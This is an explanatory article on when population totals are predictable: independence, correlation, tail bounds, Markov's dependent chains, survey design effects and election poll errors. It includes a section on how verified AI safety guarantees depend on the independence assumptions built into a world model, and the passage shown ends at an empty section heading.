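# When large populations are predictable: the independence assumption, correlated choices and AI safety bounds

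## Why can a total be predictable when no single choice is?

A population aggregate is a total or an average over many individuals, such as the number of emergency calls made in a city in a day, the share of boys among a year's newborns, or the number of an insurer's customers who die before sixty. These figures often change little from one day or year to the next, even though nobody can say which people will call or die. Probability theory explains that when individuals vary independently around their averages, the deviations above and below mostly cancel, and what remains is small relative to the total. Independence is the most important condition for this cancellation, but not the only one. Insurers rely on the cancellation, and some proposals for proving that an AI system is safe might come to rely on it too, because such proofs need a mathematical description of what large numbers of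 people will do.

Births are a classic case. In his 1845 thesis, the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev used a French count of 215,599 newborns, of whom 110,312 were boys. He calculated a probability of 0.9999698 that the underlying chance of a boy lay between about 50.7% and 51.6% (Seneta, 2013, *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*), but he could have said almost nothing about the sex of the next child in any particular family.

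### One caller and a million callers

Suppose each person in a city of one million has a 1% chance of calling the emergency line on any given day, and the line can handle 20,000 calls a day. How likely is an overload?

Write Xᵢ for the choice of person i, with Xᵢ = 1 if the person calls and Xᵢ = 0 if not. The expected value of Xᵢ is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities:

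E[Xᵢ] = 1 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = p = 0.01

Nobody makes a hundredth of a call, so this is no forecast for one person. The variance describes how far the outcome tends to fall from the expected value. It is the expected squared distance, and for a yes-or-no choice it works out as

Var(Xᵢ) = E[(Xᵢ − p)²] = p(1 − p) = 0.0099

The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance, which puts it back in units of calls. For a single person it is about 0.0995, almost ten times the expected value, which shows that individuals are hard to predict.

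Two more definitions concern people taken together. Choices are independent if knowing what some individuals did tells nothing about what the others did. For two people this means that the probability of both calling is p · p, or one in 10,000, and the same multiplication has to work for every larger group. Covariance measures whether two people depart from their averages together:

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[(Xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])]

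Dividing the covariance of two choices by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ, which lies between −1 and 1. Independent choices have ρ = 0, because the expected product of their deviations from their means equals the product of the expected deviations, each of which is zero.

Now add everyone up: S = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ. Expected values add whatever the dependence between people, so E[S] = np = 10,000 calls. Variances are less obliging. Squaring the total deviation produces one squared term for each person and one cross term for each ordered pair of different people:

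Var(S) = (sum of all Var(Xᵢ)) + (sum of all Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) with i ≠ j)

With a million people, there are a million squares and almost a trillion cross terms, so the cross terms can easily outweigh the squares. If the choices are independent, every cross term is zero. The variance is then np(1 − p) = 9,900, and the standard deviation of the daily total is about 99.5 calls.

A day with 10,600 calls, only 6% above the average, is therefore six standard deviations above it, and the line would still have room for another 9,400 calls. Abraham de Moivre showed in 1733 that such totals follow the bell-shaped normal curve more closely as n grows, and on that curve the probability of a total at least six standard deviations above the average is about one in a billion.

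### The law of large numbers

Chebyshev's inequality turns a variance into a probability. For any quantity X with expected value μ and finite variance, and any distance ε > 0,

Pr(|X − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ Var(X) / ε²

The proof starts from the fact that whenever X differs from μ by at least ε, the squared deviation is at least ε². The variance is the expected squared deviation, so it is at least ε² times the probability that X differs from μ by that much. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé published the argument in 1853 and Chebyshev obtained the inequality in 1867, and Seneta credits them both.

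Apply this to the average X̄ = S/n, which in the city is the share of people who call. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so under independence Var(X̄) = nσ²/n² = σ²/n, and

Pr(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (nε²)

For any fixed ε > 0, the right-hand side goes to zero as n grows. This is the weak law of large numbers. The proof uses independence to remove the cross terms from the variance of the sum. If those terms remain, the variance of the average need not shrink as n grows.

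The law of large numbers is a family of theorems with different conditions; StatLect's *Law of Large Numbers* counts dozens. In all of them, an average over many individuals settles near its expected value. Under the weak law, the average for any one large n is unlikely to miss its expected value by more than a given amount. The strong law concerns a single average as n grows without limit, which converges to its expected value with probability one. The weak law is more useful to a planner concerned with one city on one day, because the proof above gives an explicit error for a finite population. That proof requires only zero covariance between every pair of choices, not full independence.

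The total is also predictable when people differ, as long as each person's probability is fixed. Siméon Denis Poisson, who named the law of large numbers in 1837, let each trial have its own probability and showed that the observed share still approaches the average of those probabilities. If each person in half the city calls with probability 0.2% and each person in the other half with probability 1.8%, the expected total is still 10,000, and the variance drops slightly, from 9,900 to 9,836.

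The law is easy to misread as a claim that totals become steadier in absolute terms. They become less steady. Under independence the standard deviation of a total grows with the square root of n, while that of an average shrinks with the square root of n:

| People | Expected calls | Standard deviation of the total | Standard deviation of the share who call | Spare capacity that covers six standard deviations |
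|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 percentage points | 597% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.95 | 0.0995 points | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 0.00995 points | 6% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 995 | 0.000995 points | 0.6% |

Multiplying the population by 100 multiplies the typical error in the total by only 10. The surplus from a busy morning becomes a smaller share of the total as the total grows, even though the afternoon is no quieter to make up for it. As the last column shows, a town of 10,000 needs 60% spare capacity for the same protection that a city of a million gets from 6%.

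### How improbable is an overload?

Chebyshev's inequality gives a tail bound, which is an upper limit on the probability that a total exceeds a threshold. For the original question, the bound is 9,900 / 10,000², or about one in 10,000. An overload with that probability would happen about once in 28 years. The bound is loose because it uses only the variance.

A problem from Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first law of large numbers (published in 1713), shows how loose Chebyshev's inequality is. The problem is to find how many trials make the odds 1,000 to 1 that the observed proportion falls within 0.02 of a true probability of 0.6. Chebyshev's inequality gives 600,600 trials. An earlier, more laborious bound, which Chebyshev published in 1846, gives 12,242 by Seneta's calculation.

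Much sharper results come from exploiting independence in full. The best known is the Chernoff bound, for which Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, gives the usual textbook derivation. Choose a number λ > 0. The total S reaches a threshold k exactly when e^(λS) reaches e^(λk). Markov's inequality holds that a quantity which is never negative reaches a level a with probability at most its expected value divided by a, so

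Pr(S ≥ k) ≤ E[e^(λS)] / e^(λk)

The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor per person. Because the people are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values, and E[e^(λS)] = (pe^λ + 1 − p)ⁿ. A million separate factors, each only slightly above one, now stand over a denominator that grows faster. It remains to pick the λ that makes the bound smallest. For a threshold of k = qn, with q above p, the result is

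Pr(S ≥ qn) ≤ e^(−nD), where D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far a probability of q is from a probability of p. (The factor e^(−D) appears, in other notation, in Chebyshev's bound of 1846.) For the city, p = 0.01 and q = 0.02, so D ≈ 0.003914. Multiplying D by a million gives about 3,914, so the probability of 20,000 or more calls is at most about e^(−3,914), or roughly 10^(−1,700).

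Hoeffding's inequality covers quantities other than yes-or-no choices. As Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, states it, for independent Xᵢ that each lie between limits aᵢ and bᵢ,

Pr(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / sum of all (bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

Each person in the city contributes 0 or 1, so the sum in the denominator is one million, and the bound for an excess of t = 10,000 calls is e^(−200). This is far weaker than Chernoff's figure because the formula doesn't account for how rare calls are. *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994, a reprint of his 1963 paper) derived bounds that depend only on the endpoints of the ranges, which is convenient when little else is known.

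| Bound | What it assumes about dependence | 10,600 calls or more | 20,000 calls or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | no correlation between any two people | 0.0275 | 0.0001 |
| Hoeffding | full independence | 0.49 | about 10^(−87) |
| Chernoff | full independence | about 2 × 10^(−8) | about 10^(−1,700) |

The true probability of an overload is at most the bound, 10^(−1,700), plus the probability that the bound's assumptions fail on that day. Someone who very confidently puts the second probability at one in a million gets an upper limit of about one in a million, because 10^(−1,700) is negligible by comparison. The bound is therefore not an estimate of how often emergency lines fail, and no record of calls could test a number that small.

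### Three assumptions that are easy to merge

People who appeal to "large numbers" often treat three separate assumptions as one. The calculation for the city needs all three, and any one can fail while the others hold.

Predicting the total requires a known and stable probability. Suppose that on a very hot day everyone's chance of calling rises to 2%, while people still decide independently given that chance. The expected total is then 20,000, with a standard deviation of only 140. The total is still predictable for someone who knows the new probability, but a planner using the old one will expect the wrong number of calls, and the line is overloaded on about half of such days. Poisson's theorem allows probabilities to differ between people, but the planner's prediction can still be wrong if their average changes without the planner's knowledge. Bernoulli wanted to estimate an unknown p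 from observed frequencies. A million independent observations would give a very close estimate for the period they came from, but they wouldn't establish that the same p applies tomorrow.

Independence can fail even when every individual probability is correct. Suppose a single lottery each morning, with a 1% chance of success, decides whether everyone in the city calls. Each person still calls on 1% of days and the expected total is still 10,000, but the actual total is always either zero or one million. Every pair of people has ρ = 1, the standard deviation is 99,500 instead of 99.5, and the line fails on one day in a hundred. Even a careful survey of individual habits would not distinguish this city from one where people choose independently.

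The remaining assumption is that no individual dominates. Each resident above makes at most one call. If a single faulty alarm system could place 15,000 calls in a day, it would raise the denominator in Hoeffding's formula from one million to about 226 million, and the bound on the probability of 10,000 excess calls would rise from e^(−200) to 0.41.

### From a statistic to a safety guarantee

These distinctions matter for one kind of AI safety argument. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour, because testing alone can miss serious failures. The guarantee has three components.

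The world model is a mathematical description of the system's environment. Formally, it takes a state of the world and an action by the AI, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens and what the system observes next. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable, often with a maximum probability of violation. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy (the rule the AI uses to choose its actions). The verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates that number, and the guarantee holds if the result falls within a permitted range.

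Suppose an AI system sets the staffing of the emergency line. The specification might require that the probability of calls exceeding capacity be at most one in a million per day. The world model might treat the daily total as the sum of a million independent choices, each with a 1% chance of producing a call. The verifier would then need little more than the Chernoff calculation to show that a staffing plan covering 20,000 calls meets the specification by an enormous margin.

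A population statistic avoids two difficulties in modelling individual behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often have to include human behaviour, but they doubt that a model of human beings can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they remark that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest nondeterminism instead, in which the model gives a set of possible behaviours without probabilities and the guarantee must hold for all of them. If the set for each resident is simply "calls or does not call", the worst case is a million calls, and a line with 20,000 places cannot be guaranteed to suffice. A population statistic needs no theory of why anyone calls, and it replaces 2^(1,000,000) possible combinations of choices with a single number between zero and one million. Dalrymple and colleagues note in general terms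 that a more abstract description of the world can make verification more tractable, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

In the city example, the abstraction leaves out who acts together with whom. The verifier cannot supply this information, because a proof of this kind holds relative to the world model, and independence is part of that model. The verifier's certificate of e^(−3,914) would be formally correct even if the real city were the one with the morning lottery.

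## Do choices have to be independent for their average to settle?

Choices don't have to be independent for their average to settle, although a prominent Russian mathematician argued otherwise in 1902. An average over many people still settles if each person's choice is at most weakly correlated with most of the others. The tiny overload probabilities in the city example require a much stronger assumption, and a settled average is not evidence that overload is that unlikely.

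### Nekrasov, Markov and free will

Pavel Nekrasov graduated from an Orthodox seminary before he became a professor of mathematics in Moscow. In 1902 he took up the "social physics" that Adolphe Quetelet had published in 1835. *Statistical Regularity and Free Will* (Seneta, 2003) recounts that he treated independence between people as the main cause of stable social statistics. He argued, roughly, that voluntary acts resemble independent trials because they have no causal connection with one another. He also held that the law of large numbers applies only to independent trials. Since social statistics obey the law, he concluded that people act independently, and therefore freely.

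Accounts of Nekrasov's mathematical claim differ slightly. Basharin, Langville and Naumov, in *The Life and Work of A. A. Markov*, quote him as calling independence a necessary condition for the law of large numbers. Seneta (1996), in *Markov and the Birth of Chain Dependence Theory*, says he claimed that *pairwise* independence is necessary, a weaker demand because it concerns only two people at a time. Andrei Markov, Nekrasov's opponent in St Petersburg, mentioned both versions in a rebuke of 1912, which Oscar Sheynin translated for the collection Nekrasov, *Theory of Probability* (2004). Both versions are false. According to Seneta's biography of Markov in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Andrei Andreevich Markov*, Nekrasov said he had examined the logic by which Chebyshev's inequality yields the law. But that proof shows only that independence is sufficient.

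Markov replied in 1906 with a family of dependent sequences that obey the law. He ended the paper by stating that independence is not a necessary condition, and never mentioned Nekrasov by name. According to Seneta (2020), Markov's papers on chains had the broader aim of extending both the weak law and the central limit theorem (the theorem behind the normal curve) to dependent quantities. The law fails under some kinds of dependence, as the morning lottery shows, and Markov did not claim otherwise.

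Inferring free will from independence is a separate problem. In 1903 the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz complained, in an article that Sheynin also translated, that Nekrasov called mathematical independence "freedom" and then treated it as free will, and elsewhere as political freedom. Even if the law did require independence, stable crime figures would show only that crimes were independent, which does not imply free will, since dice rolls are independent too.

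### The general condition

The formula for the variance of a total becomes simpler for an average if each person's own variance counts as a covariance with themselves:

Var(X̄) = (1/n²) · (sum of Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) over all i and j)

The right-hand side is the average covariance. For yes-or-no choices, the n terms with i = j add at most 1/(4n), which goes to zero as n grows. So the variance of the average goes to zero exactly when the average covariance between different people does. The weak law then follows from Chebyshev's inequality.

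For yes-or-no choices the condition is also necessary. An average that always lies between 0 and 1, and is very unlikely to be far from its expected value, must have a small variance. (Quantities without such limits can obey the weak law even when their variance is infinite.)

The average can therefore settle even if some pairs of choices are strongly correlated, provided that there are few such pairs relative to n². But it does not settle if every pair shares even a small correlation, because the average covariance then does not shrink as the population grows. In the lottery city, the covariance of every pair is 0.0099 at any population size.

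### A million people in a chain

Markov's simplest example has two states, which here are calling and not calling. The city's residents are in a row, and earlier choices affect each person's choice only through the choice of the person just before. A person calls with probability a if the previous person called, and with probability b if not. The difference between these probabilities is δ = a − b.

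Suppose the overall probability of a call is still p = 0.01 and δ = 0.5. This requires a = 0.505 and b = 0.005, so someone whose predecessor called is about a hundred times as likely to call as someone whose predecessor did not. That's strong dependence between neighbours, but it fades quickly. If one person calls, the person m places further on calls with probability

p + (1 − p)δᵐ

Multiplying this by p gives the probability that both call, and subtracting p² gives the covariance, p(1 − p)δᵐ. The correlation is therefore δᵐ, which is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for people two places apart, and less than one in a million for people twenty places apart.

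Each person has at most two others at any given distance, one on each side. With positive δ, the variance of the total is therefore at most

np(1 − p) · (1 + 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …) = np(1 − p) · (1 + δ)/(1 − δ)

The variance of the sum grows only in proportion to n, so the variance of the average still shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Markov used a bound of this kind with Chebyshev's inequality in 1906, and Basharin and colleagues trace the factor (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) to his 1908 paper.

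At δ = 0.5 the factor is 3. The effective sample size falls from a million to about 333,000, which is the number of independent people whose average would vary as much. The standard deviation of daily calls rises from 99.5 to about 172. A day with 10,600 calls is then 3.5 standard deviations above the average instead of six, and under a normal distribution it occurs about once a decade instead of once in a billion days.

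An overload remains practically impossible. Repeating the Chernoff derivation for the chain, with the largest eigenvalue of a two-by-two matrix in place of the factor for each person, gives a probability of roughly 10^(−500) for 20,000 calls. Under independence the bound was 10^(−1,700), so this dependence shrinks the exponent by about two thirds.

Dependence can even make an average steadier. In 1913 Markov counted vowels among 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. The probability of a vowel was 0.128 after a vowel and 0.663 after a consonant, so δ, the difference, was −0.535. If the letters form a simple chain, which Markov thought approximately true, the factor multiplying the variance is about 0.30, and the share of vowels varies about as much as it would in 66,000 independent letters.

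The law of large numbers holds in the limit for any fixed δ strictly between −1 and 1, but a city has a finite population. At δ = 0.9999 the factor is nearly 20,000, so a million people are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. The standard deviation would be around 14,000 calls, more than the expected total. A planner therefore can't tell whether a million people is enough just from knowing that the law applies to this chain.

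### Dependence that fades with distance

Mixing conditions extend this reasoning beyond Markov's chains. The mixing coefficient α(m) measures the dependence between events that involve only people up to some point in the row and events that involve only people at least m places further along. It is the largest gap, over all such pairs of events, between the probability that both happen and the product of their separate probabilities. It is zero if the two parts of the row are independent. The population is mixing if α(m) goes to zero as m grows.

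For yes-or-no choices, the absolute value of the covariance between two people m places apart is one of these gaps, so it is at most α(m). Most pairs in a long row are far apart, so if α(m) goes to zero as m grows, the average covariance goes to zero as the row gets longer, and the weak law follows.

Markov proved in 1906 that a chain with finitely many states has this fading memory whenever every state can directly follow every other. Two rows that start from different states have overlapping probabilities for the next state, because every state is possible from both. The forecasts for a person further along average over these probabilities, so they lie closer together than the most extreme forecasts did one step earlier. Each step multiplies the largest difference by at most a constant below one, so after many steps the starting point has almost no effect.

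Mixing requires influence to weaken with some form of distance, such as time or geography. In the lottery city, α(m) is at least 0.0099 at every distance, because the same draw affects residents however far apart they live. A national broadcast would have a similar effect.

### Dependence that stays inside small groups

When distance is not a natural way to describe which choices depend on each other, a dependency graph may be. The graph has a point for each person and lines between people whose choices may depend on each other. If no line connects two groups of people, then knowing everything the first group did must give no information about the second. This is a stricter condition than requiring every two people without a line between them to be independent.

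Suppose the city consists of 250,000 households of four. Choices within a household may depend on each other in any way, but the households are independent of one another. The residents can be split into four sets, each containing one member of every household, so that the choices within each set are independent. If the city's total exceeds its expected value by 10,000, at least one set's total must exceed its own expected value by at least 2,500. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−50) for each set, so the probability for the city is at most four times that, or about 8 × 10^(−22).

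The mathematician Svante Janson proved a version that removes the factor of four and also covers graphs in which the groups overlap. If each person has lines to at most d others, the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality shrinks by a factor of at most d + 1. For households of four, d = 3, so e^(−200) becomes e^(−50).

The guarantee weakens quickly as the groups grow. With 1,000 groups of 1,000 people, the exponent falls from 200 to 0.2, and the bound on the probability of an overload is 0.82. The bound is this high partly because the inequality is loose, but the actual risk also rises. Suppose that on any day all members of a group call with probability 1%, and otherwise none do. More than 20,000 calls then arrive on about 0.15% of days, or roughly once every two years, even though 99.9% of pairs of residents are independent.

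### How much independence does the law require?

Nekrasov's question has a better version. If averages do settle, what can one infer about the dependence between individuals?

Choices don't have to be independent for their average to settle. Suppose a fair coin flip each morning decides which of two fixed halves of a population says yes, while the other half says no. The share of yes answers is exactly 50% every day, but every pair of people is perfectly correlated, positively within a half and negatively across the halves. *On the Converse Law of Large Numbers* (Keisler and Sun, 2019) uses an example of this kind to show that a stable average over the whole population is not enough to infer independence.

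Keisler and Sun's theorem starts from the stronger premise that, for some fixed share of the population between zero and one, say 30%, the results settle in *every* subpopulation of that share as the population grows. The individuals must then be asymptotically independent, which means that the proportion of pairs that are nearly independent approaches 100%, however strictly "nearly" is defined. The converse also holds. They also prove a parallel theorem for averages, in which approximate lack of correlation replaces approximate independence. For yes-or-no choices the two conditions are the same, because two such choices with zero correlation are independent.

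The theorem partly supports Nekrasov's claim. For the average to be stable in every large subpopulation, nearly all pairs must be nearly independent. Markov's chain meets that condition because nearly all pairs in a long row are far apart. But the theorem permits strong dependence among a vanishing share of pairs, and it does not support the argument about free will.

Keisler and Sun apply the result to insurance. A company with many customers and independent risks can approximately balance its budget by charging each customer the expected loss. If the risks in a population are not approximately independent, one can assemble a firm with many customers whose budget would not balance this way. In the population with the morning coin, a firm that insured only one half would pay every customer or none, even though the national total stayed the same. Insurers often exclude earthquakes, wars and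 epidemics for the same reason. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, nearly all insurers stopped writing homeowners' policies in California, where the law required them to offer earthquake cover too.

Cancellation can fail in a subpopulation that is a small share of the whole. In a city with 1,000 groups of 1,000 people, where each group acts as one, a firm that happened to insure exactly one group would have 1,000 customers whose choices did not cancel out at all. Keisler and Sun use the same construction, with n groups of n people, to show that asymptotic independence does not guarantee cancellation in subpopulations whose share of the whole shrinks to zero.

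A related problem arises in economic models with a continuum of agents, an idealised population with as many members as there are points on a line. In *Individual Randomness in Economic Models with a Continuum of Agents*, Alós-Ferrer (1998) assumes that individual uncertainty cancels exactly across the population and works out what this implies for the individuals. He has to give up full independence to keep such models mathematically tractable. He argues that this is often no loss, because many economists assume independence only because they believe some law of large numbers requires it. In some of their models, independence is impossible anyway, because if one agent meets another at random, the second must also meet the first.

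### A settled average can have a large tail

So far the dependence has mostly affected how much an average varies. For a tail bound, even perfect pairwise independence is not enough.

Ten fair coins have 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets. Flipping the coins once gives one yes-or-no result for each subset: 1 if the number of heads in it is odd and 0 if it is even. Each result is 1 with probability one half.

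Any two of these parities are independent. Two different subsets differ in at least one coin, which belongs to the first subset, say, and not the second. Turning that coin over changes the first subset's parity but not the second's. So whatever the second parity is, the first is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, as it would be for 1,023 separate coins.

If all ten coins land tails, which has probability 1/1,024, every parity is 0 and the total is zero. Otherwise, with probability 1,023/1,024, exactly 512 of the 1,023 parities are 1, so the total is 512. (Given a coin that landed heads, each subset without it can be paired with the same subset plus that coin. One member of each pair has odd parity, and the empty subset, which is not on the list, has even parity.) For 1,023 separate coins, the probability of a zero total is 1 in 2^1,023, or about 10^(−308).

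On almost every trial the parities look more stable than independent coins, whose total has a standard deviation of 16. Someone who watched a hundred trials would probably see a total of 512 every time. Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only zero correlation, shows that the probability of a zero total is at most 1/1,023. The true probability is 1/1,024, so the bound can barely be improved without information about more than two results at a time.

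The city can behave in the same way. Suppose exactly 20,001 people call on about one day in 10,100, and 9,999 or occasionally 10,000 call on other days, in proportions that keep the mean at 10,000 and the variance at 9,900. If each day's callers are selected at random from the whole population, each person calls with probability 1% and every pair of people has the same covariance. That covariance must be zero, because the variance of the total equals the sum of the individual variances. Every pair of residents is therefore independent, but the line still fails about once in 28 years.

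| City with a 1% chance of a call per person | Standard deviation of daily calls | Probability of more than 20,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 99.5 | at most about 10^(−1,700) |
| Chain with δ = 0.5 | 172 | about 10^(−500) |
| Every pair independent, with rare surges | 99.5 | about 0.01% |
| 1,000 groups that each act as one | 3,146 | about 0.15% |
| Morning lottery | 99,500 | 1% |

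The city with rare surges has the same standard deviation as the fully independent city, but its tail is far larger than the chain's, even though neighbours in the chain are correlated. The chain's tail stays small because distant stretches of the row are nearly independent as whole groups. The Chernoff bound also needs more than pairwise independence, because it multiplies a million factors, one for each person, and pairwise independence justifies multiplying only two.

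Testing triples would expose the parities, since the results for coin 1 and coin 2 determine the result for their pair. But for any fixed k, larger constructions exist in which every group of k results is independent, while the probability that all results in the population are zero falls only as a power of the population size, not exponentially.

Pairwise correlations are therefore not enough to prove a Chernoff-type tail bound, even if all of them are known exactly (estimating them from social data is a further difficulty). For the emergency line, the strongest bound they support is Chebyshev's, about one in 10,000 per day, which is too weak to show that the line meets a specification of one in a million.

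## How many independent people is a correlated population worth?

If the choices of any two people in the city have a correlation of 0.001, the average of all million choices varies as much as the average of about 999 independent choices. A correlation this small is hard to notice, because learning that one resident called today raises the probability that another did from 1% to only about 1.1%. Yet it multiplies the standard deviation of daily calls by more than 30. Survey statisticians have used the same arithmetic for decades, and most real measurements of such correlations come from their field.

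### Equal correlation between every pair

Suppose all n people have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, so that any two people have covariance ρσ². The variance of the total then has n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms:

Var(S) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(X̄) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff, the variance for n_eff independent people, gives the effective sample size:

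n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the city, the term in brackets is about 1,001. The effective sample size is therefore about 999, and the standard deviation of daily calls rises from 99.5 to about 3,150. A day with 10,600 calls would be six standard deviations above the average under independence, but with this correlation it is unremarkable. The line's 10,000 spare places now cover 3.2 standard deviations instead of 100.

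A larger population barely helps, as a rearrangement of the formula shows:

Var(X̄) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so the sum never falls below the first term. For any positive ρ, the effective sample size therefore cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| People | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.001 | Standard deviation of the share who call | The same under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
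| 100 | 91 | 1.04 percentage points | 0.995 points |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.445 points | 0.315 points |
| 10,000 | 909 | 0.330 points | 0.0995 points |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 0.315 points | 0.00995 points |
| 100,000,000 | just under 1,000 | 0.315 points | 0.000995 points |

With correlated choices, the standard deviation of the share is about 5% smaller in a country of 100 million than in a town of 10,000, whereas under independence it would be 99% smaller. In a city of a million, the spare capacity needed to cover six standard deviations is 189% of the expected calls, compared with 6% under independence.

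The larger the population, the smaller a correlation must be before a planner can ignore it. When ρ = 1/n, the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ is about 2, so in a city of a million people a correlation of one in a million roughly halves the effective sample size. Because a variance cannot be negative, a correlation shared by all pairs cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), so in a large population it can be only slightly negative.

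The formula also holds when correlations differ between pairs, if everyone has the same variance and ρ stands for the average correlation. In the Markov chain with δ = 0.5, that average is about two in a million and falls as the row gets longer, so there is no fixed ceiling on the number of independent people the population is worth.

### Households and towns

Correlation is often strongest within groups. The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two members of the same group. Suppose the city consists of groups of k people, with an intraclass correlation of ρ inside each group and independence between groups. Each person then has k − 1 correlated partners instead of n − 1, and the variance of the average is larger than under independence by the factor

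Deff = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

The American survey statistician Leslie Kish named this kind of factor the "design effect" in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate under a survey's actual design, divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect.

Weak correlation within large groups can make a total less predictable than strong correlation within small ones. With households of four and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the million residents are worth 400,000 independent people and the standard deviation of daily calls is 157. With towns of 1,000 and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 51, so the residents are worth fewer than 20,000 independent people and the standard deviation is about 710.

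Survey researchers often use the formula in reverse, to calculate the intraclass correlation from the design effect (Deff). *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a study of Australian general practice, takes Deff from statistical software and calculates the correlation as (Deff − 1)/(k − 1).

Measured intraclass correlations are usually small and differ between questions. The New Zealand health survey interviews people in clusters of neighbouring households. *Developing the design of a continuous national health survey for New Zealand* reports intraclass correlations of 0.02 for good self-rated health, 0.04 for smoking and 0.06 for eating enough fruit and vegetables. The design effects, which reflect the whole sampling design and not only the clusters, were 1.80, 1.97 and 3.84. A thousand respondents were therefore worth about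 560 independent people for the first question and 260 for the last.

Surveys of anaemia in refugee settings show the role of cluster size. *Anemia design effects in cluster surveys of women and young children* reports a median design effect of 1.54 for children and 1.20 for women, a significant difference. The median intraclass correlations (0.032 and 0.024) did not differ significantly, so the surveys probably tested more children than women in each cluster.

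These design effects are mild because the clusters are small. If all residents of a city shared a correlation of 0.03, the whole city would be worth at most 33 independent people. But a planner shouldn't copy an intraclass correlation from a health survey into a model of daily emergency calls, because the survey figure largely describes lasting differences between places, such as a neighbourhood where many people smoke. The daily total becomes less stable when people call more than usual on the *same days*, not when some people consistently call more than others.

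### Polls that miss together

The stated margin of error of an election poll usually assumes a simple random sample. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared such margins with the actual errors of 4,221 polls. The polls came from the last three weeks of 608 state-level US elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They measured each poll's error as the Republican share of two-party support in the poll minus the Republican share of the two-party vote.

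The polls' root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins implied. Intervals that should have contained 95% of results contained 73% for Senate polls, 74% for governors' races and 88% for presidential races. Effective sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so doubling the error divides the effective sample size by four. A typical poll of 800 people was therefore about as accurate as an ideal random sample of 200.

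The factor of two is an average for these polls. In the comments under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post on the study, a reader objected that bias does not usually scale with sample size, and one of the study's authors agreed that the factor should not become a general rule.

Part of the error was common to all the polls of a race. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted a model in which each election has a shared error and each poll adds its own variation. The shared error averaged 2.1 points in size for Senate races, 2.3 for governors' races and 1.2 for presidential races. The errors centred on zero across all elections, so the polls did not consistently favour one party, but polls of the same race tended to miss in the same direction. Pollsters may have trouble reaching the same kinds of people, or use similar rules to guess who will vote.

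The shared error acts like the floor ρσ² in the variance formula, with polls in place of individuals. Senate polls had a root mean square error of 3.7 points, so a shared error of 2.1 points accounts for roughly a third of the squared error, and probably more, since squaring gives extra weight to races with large shared errors. With ρ = 1/3, the formula gives a ceiling of three, so on this rough calculation, averaging any number of Senate polls is no better than averaging three polls with independent errors. Shared errors for different offices in the same state were also correlated, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.50.

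Polls of the 2024 US election were fairly accurate but shared most of their error. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), written for a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, measured errors in the lead of one candidate over the other. The average absolute error ignores direction. The average signed error counts a poll's error as positive when it overstates the Democrat's position, so misses in opposite directions cancel. If the two averages are nearly equal in size, almost all the error is in the same direction.

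| National presidential polls, last two weeks | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −3.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 2004 | +1.4 | 2.3 |
| 2008 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2012 | −3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | +1.0 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | +3.7 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | +2.5 | 2.6 |

In 2008, averaging all the polls would have given almost exactly the right result. The polls had similar absolute errors in 2012 and 2024, but averaging would have removed almost none of the error. The 2024 figures cover 60 polls from 36 firms. An error in the lead is about twice the error in one candidate's share, so a 2.5-point error in the lead corresponds to about 1.25 points on the scale Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used, close to their 1.2 for presidential races.

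The 2024 polls also agreed closely with one another. Pasek and colleagues found no sign that firms had adjusted their results to match competitors. They think the wider use of political variables in sampling and weighting reduced the spread. Most polls also assumed an electorate distributed much like that of 2020, and this assumption explains a moderate share of the common error. Close agreement between polls is therefore weak evidence that their average is right.

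### 250,000 answers worth fewer than ten

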